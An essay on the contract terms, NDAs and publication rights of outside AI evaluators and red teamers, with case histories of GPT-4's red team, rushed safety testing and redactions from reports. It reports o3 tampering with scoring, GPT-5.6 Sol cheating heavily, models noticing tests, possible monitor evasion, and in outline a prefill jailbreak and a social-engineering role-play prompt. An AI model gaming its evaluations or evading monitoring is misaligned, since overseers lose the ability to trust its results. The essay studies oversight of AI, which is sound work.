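Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo plans two public reports covering its methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo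 Research, 2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats OpenAI's agreement to them as essential to the pilot.

A separate rule covers conversations with employees. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. According to NPR, evaluators contacted by an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, but under this rule an engineer who thought a release was being rushed could not tell Apollo privately.

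There is a decent argument for requiring confirmation, since employees can be wrong or know only part of a story, and a company shouldn't have to answer for every casual remark. But Apollo can already deal with that by checking the remark against records. The rule does the most damage when people's memories are the only evidence, as with a deadline that a manager set in a meeting.

In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR looks for misbehaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR may choose its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to OpenAI's text as Mowshowitz quotes it, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which seems a fair description when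 the concern is public scrutiny.

Suppose an embedded evaluator hears from an engineer that OpenAI switched off a safety monitor for three days during training to save time. Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a second source, such as the monitor's logs. If Apollo used the logs, OpenAI could ask it to cut them as confidential, but Apollo could then tell readers that its report left out important evidence. If Transluce found the same thing while studying an internal-only model, it would probably have to leave it out of the public report. METR would be in a stronger position at Anthropic. A switched-off monitor isn't customer data, legal advice or model architecture, so METR could publish the finding unless Anthropic's list of categories includes something broader.

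Evaluators have already used the right to discuss the conditions they work under. Before its project began, Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Apollo said in early December that OpenAI had narrowed its project, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". A tester bound by the confidentiality clause in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts would have risked a breach by making either organization's statements.

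The public therefore learned within weeks that the access fell short of what Altman had promised, but this does not mean the access will improve. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A right to publish is less useful to evaluators who cannot see internal discussions of matters such as deadlines.

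### The terms side by side

The table lists the terms that are public. "None given" means that the published description includes no such date or right, although the contract itself may.

| Tester | What is secret | For how long | Who approves publication | May the tester reveal a removal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pre-launch assessors, 2025 excerpts | Almost everything learned, including the contract's terms | Two years in one template, longer for trade secrets; none given in the other | OpenAI, except for results from the released version in one template | None given |
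| OpenAI's biology bounties | Prompts, answers, findings and communications | None given | No route to publication given | None given |
| Anthropic's safeguard bounties | No specific terms public | No specific terms public | Anthropic, under HackerOne's general rules | No specific terms public |
| Epoch AI, FrontierMath | OpenAI's funding and its access to the data | Until about o3's launch | Not public | Not before the launch |
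| METR's early 2026 study of four companies | Non-public evidence that a company didn't clear | None given | METR | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | Preset categories, such as customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | None given | METR | Yes, and whether it was justified |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and results on internal-only models | None given | Transluce, after OpenAI's review | Yes, if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
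| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information and unconfirmed remarks by employees | None given | Apollo, after OpenAI's review | Yes, including a refusal to confirm |
| Outside red teamers at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | No terms public | No terms public | No terms public | No terms public |
| Government institutes | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information, partly by law | Detailed terms not public | Detailed terms not public | Detailed terms not public |
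| Vendors' crowdworkers | No terms public, though workers report strict secrecy | No terms public | No terms public | No terms public |

Until 2026, the main question in these contracts was whether the company could stop a report. In the newest contracts, the company has mostly given up that power, and the disputes are about which facts it can remove. This benefits the public because a reader who knows that something is missing can ask about it, as the Commons committee did, even if the company refuses to answer.

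A few organisations with a reputation and some bargaining power have won better terms. Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted credible evaluators after a bad summer, and an established evaluator could refuse to put its name on a report that the company controlled. A freelance chemist applying for a $25,000 bounty can't bargain this way, because OpenAI has other applicants.

The negotiators seem to have paid much less attention to how long the restrictions last. The only general expiry date in the table is the two-year limit in one of OpenAI's older templates, and the published terms for embedded evaluators include nothing like it. In 2026, a company may have a good reason to remove a detail about training, but that reason may no longer hold in 2029, when the model is obsolete and competitors have moved on. Without an expiry date, the evaluator would still need the company's permission to restore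 the detail.

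## What did the people who tested GPT-4 say in public?

Many of GPT-4's red teamers talked to journalists within weeks of its launch on 14 March 2023. They described alarming things that early versions of the model had done, and many praised OpenAI's testing. Nathan Labenz, who had tested the model for two months in 2022, had a much less flattering account of how OpenAI ran the red team. He shared part of it in March 2023 and withheld the rest until November.

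### What OpenAI published about the testing

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model finished training in August 2022, and the company began recruiting outside experts that month. It engaged more than 50, in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. They had access to "GPT-4-early", a version with minimal safeguards, and to later versions whose safeguards were still under development. OpenAI says it red-teamed the launch version internally on 10 March 2023, four days before the release.

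OpenAI published some of the worst results itself in the GPT-4 system card, which compared GPT-4-early with the launch version on prompts such as a request for ways to kill the most people with one dollar. Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models* later cited other examples from the card, including racist jokes, instructions for laundering money and letters threatening gang rape. OpenAI warned that it had cherry-picked the examples and that its red teaming was not a comprehensive evaluation. The public therefore already knew in outline how the early model behaved when testers started giving interviews. NDAs normally exempt public information, so it was fairly safe for testers to discuss these results.

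OpenAI also thanked its outside testers by name, which made them easy for journalists to find, and noted that taking part was not an endorsement of its deployment plans. The note was fair to the testers, because readers might otherwise have taken the long list of experts as support for the release. OpenAI did not publish the testers' own views on whether to release the model.

### The first month after launch

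Labenz co-founded Waymark, a company that makes video adverts with AI. About a day after GPT-4 launched, he discussed it in *GPT4*, an episode that his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, shared with ChinaTalk. He said the early version would simply answer a question about how to kill as many people as possible. OpenAI had told the red teamers almost nothing about how it made the model and had given them little direction. But Labenz also vouched for the company, saying he had used something similarly powerful six months earlier and could confirm that OpenAI had since put a lot of work into reining it in.

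Labenz went further on 28 March, in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*. He said that when he played someone desperate to slow down AI progress, the early model recommended targeted assassination and then named people to kill, with reasons for each. He hadn't expected OpenAI to reveal its training methods, but it wouldn't tell testers its safety plans either, and he said its staff "basically had a no-comment policy on everything". He still thought the company deserved credit for holding back such a valuable product for six months. He said only that "eventually the program wound down" when describing how his own work ended.

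Aviv Ovadya, a researcher affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, published an article about the red team in Wired on 29 March. According to Adversa AI's *Towards Trusted AI Week 14* (2023), Ovadya argued that red teaming is valuable but can't overcome the harms it uncovers. Ovadya proposed adding "violet teaming", which means finding out how a system might harm an institution or public good and then using the same system to build a defence, according to a definition quoted in a presentation for the National Academies. For instance, if GPT-4 proved good at writing fraudulent messages, OpenAI would give access to people building a tool to detect them.

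Ovadya made a similar case in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*, arguing that traditional red teaming mostly protects the system, whereas GPT-4 could affect public institutions and people's trust in one another. Ovadya said many people were calling for slower development, but the economic incentives weren't there. This criticism is about what the tests covered, and someone who had never seen the early model could have made most of it.

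Other testers appeared in the press around this time. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (Gaulkin, 2023) covered the weapons specialists. Paul Röttger, who had worked on harmful content, told Tim Smith of the news site Sifted that the potential risks were "massive" because nobody could predict all the ways people would use such models.

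### The Financial Times interviews

The largest set of statements appeared in the Financial Times on 14 April 2023. For *OpenAI's red team* (2023), Murgia interviewed more than a dozen of the testers, including academics, lawyers, teachers and security researchers. Each had spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and most were paid about $100 an hour.

Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester, asked GPT-4 for a chemical weapon, and it came up with a new nerve agent. He had connected the model to plug-ins that gave it access to outside sources such as scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found somewhere to have the compound made. White expected the model to make chemistry faster and more accurate for everyone, but he saw a "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry". Murgia reports that the findings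 let OpenAI keep such results out of the public version.

Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations tested GPT-4 on cyberattacks against military systems and was surprised by how detailed its instructions were. She and other security testers found that its answers became considerably safer over the months. Roya Pakzad, who studies technology and human rights, tested the model in English and Farsi. She found that it made up more names, numbers and events in Farsi, and that even later versions stereotyped marginalised groups. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, also got prejudiced answers about particular groups.

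Maarten Sap, an expert on toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, was more positive. Sap tried to get the model to recommend conversion therapy, even posing as a religious person or someone from the American South, but it kept resisting. Sap thought OpenAI had done "a pretty darn good job" of removing overt toxicity. Many of the testers told Murgia that the pre-launch safety assessment had been rigorous.

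The sharpest remarks about a release were about plug-ins, which OpenAI had just added to ChatGPT to let it book and order things through companies such as Expedia. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, feared a world with humans "out of the loop", in which a chatbot might get into someone's bank account or send the police to their house. He wanted much more robust safety evaluations before AI could "wield the power of the internet". OpenAI said it had tested plug-ins before launching them.

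Two other testers wanted scrutiny to continue after the launch. Heather Frase of Georgetown University proposed a public ledger of incidents involving language models, and the labour economist Sara Kingsley suggested advertising the models' risks "like a nutrition label". Nobody quoted in the article complained about how much time they had or how OpenAI had treated their reports. The newspaper lists Labenz among the people it interviewed, but the article doesn't quote him.

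### The story Labenz told in November

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Labenz thought his dealings with a board member might help people understand the decision. He told the full story on his podcast on 22 November and in a written account, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*. He then discussed it with 80,000 Hours, which replayed the podcast account at length.

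Labenz got access to the model in late August 2022 as an OpenAI customer. It was a helpful-only version, trained to give answers that human raters liked. He asked to join a safety review, and OpenAI invited him to its red team's Slack channel. He then worked on the model for about 80 hours a week, unpaid, for two months.

The red team disappointed Labenz. It had about 30 members, of whom perhaps half were active, and most of them weren't skilled at writing prompts. In 2022, a language model could fail at a task simply because the prompt was badly worded. One tester reported no improvement over GPT-3, which Labenz was sure was a mistake. OpenAI offered little coaching. It also told the testers not to run benchmarks, so they could not easily compare the model with others.

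Late in the project, OpenAI supplied a "safety" version that it expected to refuse harmful requests. The model refused when asked directly how to kill the most people possible. But when Labenz wrote the first few words of a friendly reply for it, the model continued the reply and helped, and every other simple trick he tried also worked. He reported this, and an OpenAI employee replied that they couldn't reproduce it.

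Labenz asked whether the model had to meet any conditions before its release, and what OpenAI would do if it couldn't control a more powerful one. OpenAI's staff said they couldn't discuss it. He told them that he supported launching GPT-4, which he thought was too weak to cause a catastrophe, but that its successor might be too dangerous to release unless safety improved. He also warned that their silence put him in "an uncomfortable position" and that he felt he had to tell someone else.

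Labenz first consulted a few friends in AI safety, who had heard only rumours about GPT-4. They advised him to approach the board of the nonprofit that governed OpenAI. The board member he spoke to had seen a demonstration of the model but had never used it. This astonished Labenz, who had been using it for two months as an ordinary customer. The board member promised to look into his concerns.

Soon afterwards the staff in charge of the red team asked Labenz to join a video call, and they removed him from the project for talking to people outside OpenAI. Another red teamer had told them about his conversations. Labenz believes this colleague feared that news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build more. The board member then wrote that OpenAI's team said Labenz had been guilty of "indiscretions", and that the board member would handle the matter internally from then on.

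Labenz considered going to a major newspaper or a member of Congress but decided to wait. A few weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4. The public found ways around its safeguards on the first day, but the safeguards held up far better than the ones he had tested. He emailed the team to say how pleased he was. He later advised them to tell red teamers more about their plans, and they said they would do some things differently next time.

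In 2022 Labenz feared that OpenAI's safety effort might be negligent. By the time he told the story a year later, he thought it had been serious all along and that he had seen an early and narrow part of it. If he had gone to a newspaper in October 2022, the article would probably have been harsher on OpenAI than he later thought fair. That counts in favour of some delay, but OpenAI could have corrected his impression at the time by answering his questions. He was asking only whether it had a reasonable plan for getting the model under control, not how it had trained it.

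### How well the account holds up

Other sources confirm parts of the account. OpenAI's examples show that GPT-4-early answered violent and hateful requests, and the security testers Murgia interviewed also saw safeguards improve during the project. Murgia's pay figures match what Labenz had heard about other testers.

Labenz counted about 30 red team members, while OpenAI reported more than 50 experts. The counts may differ because he left after two months of a longer project, and some experts may never have used the Slack channel. His complaint about low engagement fits Murgia's finding that testers put in 10 to 40 hours each. At 80 hours a week, Labenz would have worked more than 600 hours in two months. But short hours don't prove that the experts did poor work, since a chemist may not need 600 hours to establish that a model can help with a nerve agent.

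Labenz's description is harder to reconcile with the accounts of testers who called the process rigorous. They may have been thinking of the later months, after he had left. They may also have been judging how OpenAI handled their own subject, whereas Labenz was worried about whether it could control the model at all. Sherwood News got a mixed picture from the four OpenAI red teamers it spoke to in autumn 2024. Most found the process robust and said that OpenAI acted on their feedback. One GPT-4 tester described the staff running it as "a bunch of very busy people trying to do infinite work". The testing was hectic, but OpenAI didn't appear to be rushing it.

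Labenz is the only source for the meeting with the board member and the removal. He kept everyone else involved anonymous, so those events are difficult to confirm or deny. He says "indiscretions" was the exact word in the board member's message, but admits that his memory of their conversation may have changed with retelling. His account is more believable because it includes details that don't flatter him, such as his support for the launch and his later change of mind.

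Labenz's theory about Altman's dismissal is weaker. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours pointed out that almost everyone involved had since denied that the dispute was about a specific safety disagreement. Labenz himself doubted that his complaint had led to the dismissal. Even if he was wrong about the board's motives in 2023, his account of what happened to him in 2022 could still be accurate.

### Why he waited

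Labenz does not mention signing an NDA in the essay or the 80,000 Hours interview, or give one as a reason for his silence. In the essay, he criticises AI companies in general for keeping red teamers' findings under NDA, because he thinks the public has a right to know what the most advanced systems can do. He may well have signed something as a customer or a tester. OpenAI evidently expected confidentiality, since it removed him for talking to outsiders.

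The reasons he gives have little to do with contracts. He didn't want to advertise ways of committing crimes. He thought almost any telling of the story would seem like an attack on OpenAI, however carefully he put it. He also worried about damaging his relationship with the company, which featured Waymark on its website, and after his removal he didn't want any more "tit for tat". In November 2023, when people were trying to understand Altman's dismissal, he trusted that OpenAI's staff would take the story in the right spirit.

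Labenz also stayed silent about a flaw in the product on sale. In 2022 he had told the model to play a criminal hacker who must trick someone into revealing their mother's maiden name, and who would go to jail if caught. The model complied, and he reported it to OpenAI in the required format. The same prompt worked on the version OpenAI launched in March 2023. He tried it again after each update and emailed OpenAI every time, and OpenAI thanked him for the feedback. GPT-4 Turbo, released in November, refused the blatant version of the prompt but still complied with a subtler one.

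Any customer could have discovered that GPT-4 would do this, but only Labenz and OpenAI could know that a red teamer had reported the problem months before launch and that the company had released the model without fixing it. The public got this direct evidence of how OpenAI used its testers' work eight months late. OpenAI may have had a decent reason to put other fixes first, as Labenz accepts, but nobody could ask for it until they knew about the report.

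### What came out early and what came out late

Findings about the model came out fastest. OpenAI published many of them on launch day, and testers added their own vivid examples within a month. Most of these concerned early versions, so they didn't show that the product on sale was unsafe. If anything, they made OpenAI look careful, because the worse the early model was, the more the company seemed to have improved it.

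Early criticism of the testing was mild or general. Ovadya wanted tests to cover harm to society, and Labenz said in March that OpenAI had told its testers little. The specific complaints, about inactive testers, a "safety" version that didn't work and a tester removed for going to the board, all date from November. Labenz discussed his red teaming again in May, in the Future of Life Institute interview *Nathan Labenz on the Cognitive Revolution, Red Teaming GPT-4, and Potential Dangers* (2023). But by his own account he had never told the story of the removal before November, although he had plenty of opportunities, including his own podcast.

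Hardly any tester criticised the release of GPT-4 itself. Hendrycks objected to plug-ins, and Labenz, the harshest critic of the testing, had recommended the launch. Perhaps most testers agreed with him. Those who disagreed may have kept quiet, or testers may not have known enough to judge. Labenz said that OpenAI gave his group no timetable and no conditions for release, which would have made it hard for them to tell whether the company was rushing the release.

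It is unclear whether OpenAI approved the early interviews. Murgia doesn't mention permission, but OpenAI commented for the article, so it knew about the story before it appeared. More than a dozen testers, about a quarter of the red team, agreed to speak to her, many of them on the record. It is unlikely that so many people would have risked breaking a contract, so they probably had permission or believed they didn't need it. Labenz doesn't mention asking OpenAI before he published in November.

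The testers Sherwood News interviewed a year and a half after the launch were more cautious. Two of the four asked to remain anonymous because of their NDA, although their comments in the article are mostly harmless. One said OpenAI had provided five or six versions of GPT-4o over three months. Sherwood News describes the NDAs as covering "certain specifics of the vulnerabilities" that testers observe, which would leave them free to describe the schedule. Either the NDAs covered more than that or the testers were unsure what they covered.

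The terms OpenAI published in 2025 would have made the 2023 interviews much riskier. White's nerve agent result came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI never released, so the publication clause would have required him to keep the result confidential even after the launch.

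## How did the public learn that some models were tested in a hurry?

GPT-4's testers told journalists a lot about what the early model could do but very little about whether anyone was rushing its release. The clearest evidence of haste with GPT-4 came in June 2024, more than a year after its launch, from a former OpenAI employee whose job had been to forecast AI progress.

### The Bing test in India

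In late 2022 Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine on users in India, and by the end of November some were complaining about it on the company's public help forum. Fortune (2023) reports that the chatbot told a user named Gupta, "You are alone and powerless." When Gupta suggested sharing screenshots of the exchange, the chatbot called this "a futile and desperate attempt", according to the same article.

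The complaints got little attention until February 2023, when Microsoft launched the new Bing more widely and the chatbot became hostile to journalists too. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus then pointed out the old forum posts, according to Futurism. Semafor noted at the time that Microsoft had not at first revealed that it had tested the chatbot in India. Users there had discovered the behaviour more than two months before the launch, though Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, may have been right that it "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

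Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. An alleged breach of this procedure stayed secret until Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in April 2024, described it to Roose (2024) of the New York Times. He said he had heard from others that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. He added that the board found out from reports of Bing's strange behaviour and did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

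Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw at first denied that the tests in India had used any OpenAI model. After the article came out, Microsoft looked again and acknowledged that Bing had run a small trial that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had approved the trial only afterwards. It isn't clear whether that model wrote the messages Gupta received.

Microsoft's denial influenced press coverage before it was reversed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned readers hoping for jaw-dropping allegations that they would be disappointed, and noted that Microsoft rejected Kokotajlo's one specific complaint. The NZ Herald ran the first version of the article, which contains the denial but not the reversal.

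Earlier public statements had not revealed a missed review. In a 2023 policy document, Microsoft said the two companies had used the board's process for several advanced models, including GPT-4. This was accurate about the eventual release but left out the trial. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against putting GPT-4 into Bing too early, according to Dixit (2023), in *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. So the public could know within months that the partners had disagreed about speed, but not that one of them had skipped a safety check.

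More information emerged in April 2026, more than three years after the test, when the New Yorker published a long investigation of Sam Altman. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a passage in which an employee asks the board member Tasha McCauley whether she knows about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefings. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the matter "just was kind of completely ignored".

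The users in India could post what they saw, but they couldn't know which model they were talking to or who had failed to approve it. The people who knew worked for the two companies, so an outside red teamer's NDA had little bearing on what the public could learn.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In July the Washington Post reported, in an article reprinted in the Sun Journal, that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. The tests were the first big use of the company's Preparedness Framework, its new procedure for checking whether a model could help cause mass deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

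The story came from three people who feared retaliation and would not give their names. One said OpenAI had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", and added, "We basically failed at the process." The "we" suggests an insider. Former employees who spoke under their own names gave less detail than the anonymous sources gave about GPT-4o. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and William Saunders described a pattern of rushed safety work.

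OpenAI didn't dispute that the tests were done in a week. Its spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future. A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said a week had been enough to finish the tests, but the timing had been "squeezed" and this was "just not the best way to do it".

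This person also gave a reasonable defence. In April, company leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held practice runs and had human evaluators standing by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. That preparation made a week of testing more useful than it would otherwise have been. But the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have little time to analyse them. The group might therefore have missed a problem that called for launching the earlier version.

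Most outside red teamers could not have exposed the rushed testing. They had access to versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June, from more than two months before the launch until about six weeks after it, according to OpenAI's system card, which the blogger miclchen quotes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. A red teamer asked in May whether OpenAI had allowed enough time could honestly have said yes, because the rush was in a different set of tests. The human evaluators booked for that week might have noticed the pressure, but the staff who ran the process were much better placed to describe it.

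### From months to days

On 11 April 2025, Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the new o3 model had only days. Sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

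City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," and called the approach reckless. The anonymous tester could be an employee or an outsider. If the tester was an outsider, this is a rare case of an outside tester condemning a rushed test while it was still going on.

The Financial Times also reported that a former technical employee objected to testing checkpoints instead of the finished model. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to what it released. The newspaper also found that OpenAI had run some of its most demanding misuse tests only on older models. In these tests, testers give a model extra training on specialised data to see how dangerous it could become. Readers could partly check this finding in OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, which gave such a result for GPT-4o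 but none for newer models. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The "six months" for GPT-4 and the "days" for o3 are not directly comparable. GPT-4's six months were roughly the time between the end of training and the launch, and many of its outside testers worked for a week or less. A team with automated tests may also do more in a week than a volunteer could in several months. And some o3 testers had more than days, since METR had about three weeks. The report is still good evidence that some testers thought they had too little time. It is also the only one of these leaks to appear before the model's launch, which came five days later.

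### Evaluators who said their time was short

METR published its own test results on the day o3 came out. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's warning: "This evaluation was conducted in a relatively short time." METR added that "we only tested the model with simple agent scaffolds", meaning basic versions of the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It expected that o3 could score higher if testers put more effort into drawing out its abilities. METR's figures were therefore closer to a minimum than to a full measure of o3's abilities, which is a serious limitation in a test meant to rule out dangerous ones.

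OpenAI wrote in its system card for o3 that METR's work "spanned 15 days". METR said three weeks, which could also be right because three weeks contain 15 working days. OpenAI's summary left out METR's remark that this was a short time, but it linked to the full report. The summary did include some unflattering results, such as o3 successfully tampering with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts at a task where it was supposed to make a program run faster. METR saw no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but noted that the outputs it examined would not necessarily reveal this.

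Evaluators and companies have disclosed many other short tests. miclchen used Claude to compile most of a list of them and then spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain mistakes, but the list quotes the original reports:

- METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024. METR found that the model did no better than the best public model it had tested, but "could not confidently upper-bound" its capabilities.
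- METR got a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the release in February 2025.
- METR said of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, that "most of the work reported here was conducted in a single week".
- The UK AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025. Anthropic itself described the arrangement as "fairly short notice".
- The UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its launch in February 2026.
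- SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for independent evaluations, says that substantially new systems often need at least that long. Of the recent models on miclchen's list, only GPT-5 comes close. METR received it four weeks before launch and worked on it for three. A shorter test can be good enough for a model that differs little from the last one, so testing for fewer than 20 business days isn't proof of recklessness.

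Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch and found that the model often recognised when it was being tested. Getting useful results would have required new experiments, which Apollo expected to take a long time, so it "decided to not provide any formal assessment". Anthropic published this decision in its system card. The decision was clearer to readers than a weak result with a footnote, which they could easily have mistaken for a pass.

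More testing time wouldn't solve every problem. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated so often that METR's estimate of the length of task it could complete was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR said neither figure was a robust measurement. It also warned that future models might learn to evade OpenAI's monitoring, and that checking for this would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-launch test doesn't provide. OpenAI has since planned to give outside testers earlier access, but when Constantin (2026) reported the plan in September in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, the company had not named a partner or set access terms.

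Also in September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the UK AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. An evaluator without access has no test report in which to complain, so the public heard about this from the press and had no such report to compare the coverage with.

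The contract wording that OpenAI published in 2025 would normally make the length of a test confidential, so these statements don't show that evaluators under contract are free to say when a test was too short. The statements appeared because the company agreed to them, didn't object, or had already published the length itself. They are also mild. In April 2025 METR called its time on o3 "relatively short", while an anonymous tester called OpenAI's approach reckless. METR may have been less worried, since it didn't think o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back also has an obvious reason to choose milder words.

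### The cases compared

The table gives the main cases. "Delay" runs from the test in India for Bing and from the model's launch for the rest.

| Case | What was short or missing | Who revealed it | Named? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India, 2022 | Safety board's review before the test | Former OpenAI employee, later confirmed by Microsoft | Yes | About a year and a half |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | One week for catastrophic-risk tests | Three people familiar with the matter, at least one apparently an insider; OpenAI confirmed the week | No | Two months |
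| o3, 2025 | Days for some testers | A current tester and other sources | No | None; reported five days before launch |
| GPT-4.5, 2025 | Checkpoint supplied a week before release | Outside evaluator, METR | Yes | None |
| o3, 2025 | Three weeks and only simple scaffolds | Outside evaluator, METR | Yes | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | UK institute given access a week before launch | Anthropic | Yes | None |
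| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Three working days for the UK institute; no formal assessment from Apollo | Anthropic | Yes | None |

Outside evaluators and the companies themselves disclosed how many days testing lasted, usually at launch. Insiders revealed other details, such as a skipped review or a party planned before the results were in, but they either waited to speak or stayed anonymous. No named outside tester in the table revealed anything about haste that the company was trying to hide. Labenz's account of GPT-4 embarrassed OpenAI, but he complained about how the company ran the red team, not about a deadline.

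This may be because NDAs are very effective at keeping outside testers quiet. It may also be because outsiders see too little of a company's schedule to know when it is rushing, as with GPT-4o, or because they mostly had enough time. The table would look the same in each case. But it does show that relaxing the testers' NDAs would not have been enough to expose the Bing trial or GPT-4o's single week, because most of the people who knew about them were employees, who also had confidentiality duties.

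The table can't show how often rushed testing stays secret, because the share of such episodes that eventually leak can't be worked out from the known cases. Three of the table's cases are leaks, which would suggest about one hidden case if three-quarters of all such episodes leak, but 27 if only one in ten does.

It is also a poor guide to which companies rush most. All three leaks involve OpenAI. It may have hurried more than its rivals, but it also fell out very publicly with its safety staff and gets more press attention than most companies. Anthropic appears twice because it published unflattering details about its own testing. miclchen's list has one entry for Google DeepMind, where outside testers had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks", and none for Meta or xAI. A company that discloses nothing about its testing, or lets no outsiders test its models, can't appear on a list of disclosed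 testing times.

The delays in the table are also misleading, because a recent case appears there only if it became public quickly. If a company skipped a safety review in the summer of 2026 and the news took as long to emerge as it did with Bing, the public would not hear about it until early 2028.

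## What have companies cut from evaluators' published reports?

METR often states in its reports what the company had the right to remove and whether the removals changed METR's conclusions. These statements are the most direct source on what companies cut. Nearly everything METR has reported losing is evidence rather than conclusions, and without the evidence readers can't check the conclusions. If a company suppressed a conclusion, such as a judgement that a model is too dangerous to release, readers might never learn that anyone had reached it.

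### The GPT-5 report

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI launched the model. In a "note on independence", METR said that it had worked under an NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

OpenAI used this power to make some fairly small cuts. Besides the context about an interim report, Sato said OpenAI cut some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist", including its specific language. The checklist covered facts about the model that METR had asked OpenAI to confirm because METR couldn't establish them by testing. METR said that none of the cuts affected its conclusions.

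That is reassuring about GPT-5's abilities, but less so about OpenAI's conduct. METR had sent OpenAI the interim report on 1 August, six days before the launch. The missing context might be trivial, or it might help show what OpenAI knew when it made its final decision. METR could truthfully say that removing it didn't change its conclusions, because those were about the model, not how OpenAI handled the findings. The exact wording of the checklist could also matter, since "we did not do this in training" is a stronger assurance than "we are not aware of having done this".

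### Reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports

With Anthropic, METR has more often reviewed the company's own account of a risk. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage, meaning act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR (2025) reviewed the argument that October. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the redactions and answered further questions in writing and in conversation. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment and discussed the redactions in its public review.

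METR had read both versions of the report, so it could say whether the public one gave a fair picture. With an ordinary redacted report, readers can't tell whether the company cut a trade secret or an embarrassing test result.

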